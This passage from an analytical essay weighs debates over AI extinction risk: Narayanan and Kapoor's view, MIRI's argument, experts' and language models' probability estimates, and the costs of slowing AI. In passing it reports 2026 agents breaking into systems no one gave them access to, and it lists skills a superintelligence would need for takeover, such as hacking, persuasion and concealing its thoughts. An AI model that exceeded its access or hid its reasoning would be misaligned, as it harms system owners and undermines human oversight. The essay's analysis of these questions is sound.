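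This is a strong argument about present models, because people gave them nearly all the power they have, and a company can take it away. But the break-ins of 2026 are small counterexamples, because the agents got into systems that no one had given them access to. Models that are good at hacking can turn some of their ability into power without permission.

The claim about slow adoption has also had critics from the start. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption, speed limits on AI progress, and the idea that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. dkalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to remove many of the obstacles to adoption. The evidence so far is mixed. Software companies adopted AI very quickly and let it write most of their code, while much of the rest of the economy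 has moved slowly.

Slow adoption doesn't help much against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can skip the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay experts to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids.

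They prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful models, because a restriction depends on a single barrier, which fails within months because open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have been freely available and in some respects "superhuman" for years, and that defenders ended up benefiting from them. They acknowledge that the change did harm at first, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also concede that governments have so far done little about resilience.

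In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, partly because he thinks that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory would put everyone out of work overnight. METR's findings at Anthropic, which came out a few months later, bear directly on this exception, though they don't prove that a break has happened. Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement has begun, so he and Narayanan disagree mainly about whether AI is about to stop being an ordinary technology, and less about how ordinary technologies spread.

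### "If anyone builds it"

At the other extreme are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "It" is superintelligence. They and four others made a shorter case in a separate essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building one would therefore be lethally dangerous. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

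On the first point, they cite Go, where programs went within about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Top scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost as suddenly in 2026. These examples are good evidence that AI can quickly pass human ability in a game with clear rules. They don't show whether the same would happen in strategy or politics, where a program can't play millions of practice rounds.

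The claim about wrong goals has some support from experiments such as the one with CoinRun, where the program learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. But "very likely" is a strong claim to base on such examples. Present models mostly do what people ask, and retraining reduced some of the faults behind the break-ins. MIRI would answer that a superintelligence might be the first system that people could not stop, and they would get no second attempt if its training had gone wrong.

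Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, objects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. That seems like wishful thinking, since a system can understand what people care about without caring about it. Franzen's better objection is that people would have comparably powerful AI systems to help them against a rogue one. This works only if the defending systems don't share the rogue system's fault, and models from the same company are often trained in very similar ways.

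The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an example of someone in between. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he used to argue that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He had put off reading the book because he feared what it might oblige him to do, but he finished it within a day and thought it better than he had expected. He now thinks people in the field answered objections like his long ago, but he remains far too uncertain to recommend a position.

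Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the models of 2026 can kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor describe present AI as a tool under human control and say they don't know what comes after the period they discuss. The two camps could agree on most facts about present models. They disagree about whether it is coherent to expect superintelligence, whether it could arrive within a few years, and whether people would have time to correct mistakes.

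### Who was asked what

In September 2026, estimates of the probability of human extinction became front-page news. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios, Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

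Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, went further in October in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure expresses his view that several basic disagreements about AI remain open and won't be resolved in time, and he doesn't claim it is precise.

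Irving thinks a superintelligence would need only four kinds of skill, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other agents. Current models have some of each, but the estimate isn't about them, since *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* reports that he expects full superintelligence in two to three years.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, has given the estimate closest to present models. When he joined, he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). By November, he thought the chance that AI would take over during the following year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Way Into AI. New models could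 appear within that year, but not many generations of them.

The surveys cover much longer periods. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit. Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Participants in a forecasting tournament in late 2022 estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

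| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Expert forecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | No date given | About 50% |
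| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 10.0% |

None of these questions is limited to the models of late 2026, so a person could answer 50% to Irving's question and still think a current model has almost no chance of ending humanity.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

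Some of the spread in the estimates arises because they answer different questions. A takeover that leaves people alive counts in Christiano's row but not in Hubinger's. The word "doom" hides this difference. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

Most of the remaining difference between estimates comes from multiplying uncertain numbers together. As an invented example, suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance of superintelligence in the period and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone, which gives an estimate of 45%. Another person thinks the chances are 20% and 2%, which gives 0.4%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, though neither person has made an obvious mistake.

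Even one person's estimates can vary a lot. Geoffrey Hinton has variously put the risk at 10% within 20 years, more than 50%, and between 10% and 20%. He told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the guesses are hard to improve. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because physics lets them extrapolate from the many small ones they have observed, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their accuracy on elections is little evidence of how well they can judge the risk of extinction.

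Track records are especially poor at showing who overestimates rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the high estimates are biased, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it.

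*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. They do this for forecasts that can be checked soon. By the end of 2027, everyone will know whether time horizons reached a working month and whether a swarm of agents built Amodei's botnet. Christiano's figure can be tested much less, because a year without a takeover would be unsurprising at either 1% or 10%.

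The criticism also applies to low estimates. If nobody has a sound method, 0.38% is as much of a guess as 10%. The forecasters gave the 0.38% estimate before AI agents could do a day's work.

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for more than one number. For example, a die might have a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides that you haven't seen. You can be sure of a star on only one side in six, but as many as four sides could have one. If the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Lohn calls the one-in-six figure belief, which is the strength of the evidence for something, and the four-in-six figure plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

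An estimate of 25% for extinction could come from somebody with strong evidence on both sides, who is 25% sure that it will happen and 75% sure that it won't. It could also come from somebody who is 0.1% sure that it will, 0.3% sure that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. A government should treat the two estimates differently, because the first person has reasons to share, while the second person's estimate is mainly a reason to find out more. Most published estimates of AI risk are probably much closer to the second kind.

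### What the language models answered

Kauk's study at first seems to offer a new source of opinion, because its 241 models came from 33 developers and agreed far more than people do. Nine in ten models gave an average answer between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the answers of the same share of human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, and malicious use hardly ever came up.

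The agreement is weak evidence about the risk. The models learned from text that includes the human surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts, so the 241 models' answers may not be fully independent. Kauk makes the same point and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a very cheap model to 13% for a costly one. But price is only a rough guide to ability, and the better models may have just reproduced the literature more accurately. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, even though AI had become much more capable in the meantime. If the estimates were based on what the models can do, they would probably have risen.

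### Is a small chance enough?

Gowers gives a reason to act despite the uncertainty. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, because over eight billion people are alive. By the same arithmetic, the lowest estimate in the table, a 0.38% chance of killing today's population, amounts to about 31 million expected deaths.

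This reasoning differs from Pascal's wager, to which Richards and colleagues compared it, because the harm is finite and the probabilities people give are far above zero. Even a 0.38% chance of a crash would keep most people off a plane.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* gives a minimal version of the argument that doesn't need a precise estimate: superintelligence is probably only a matter of time, nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. A critic quoted in *The basic argument for AI safety* objects that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, given how many decades it could arrive in. That would be a fair starting point for someone who knew nothing about AI, but it is much less convincing in a decade when AI has started to speed up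 its own development.

It is harder to know what an action would achieve. Gowers's estimate of eight million lives saved depends on the mathematicians reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can measure that. They might make no difference. A badly chosen policy could increase the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic restrictions could do so. If a government relied on limiting who has powerful models and neglected its other defences, a cheaper way to train such models could leave everyone exposed.

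Cheap measures with other benefits are easy to justify. DNA screening and better security for hospitals would be worth paying for even if the risk of extinction were zero, because they also protect against ordinary terrorists and thieves. Research on controlling AI costs little compared with what companies spend building it.

Slowing AI down has a larger downside, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, is well aware of it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a guess, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to make up for them. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a far smaller reduction. If Irving's estimate is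 right, a year of useful safety work would easily achieve the 0.07-point reduction, but if the risk is 0.38%, the year would have to remove nearly a fifth of it.
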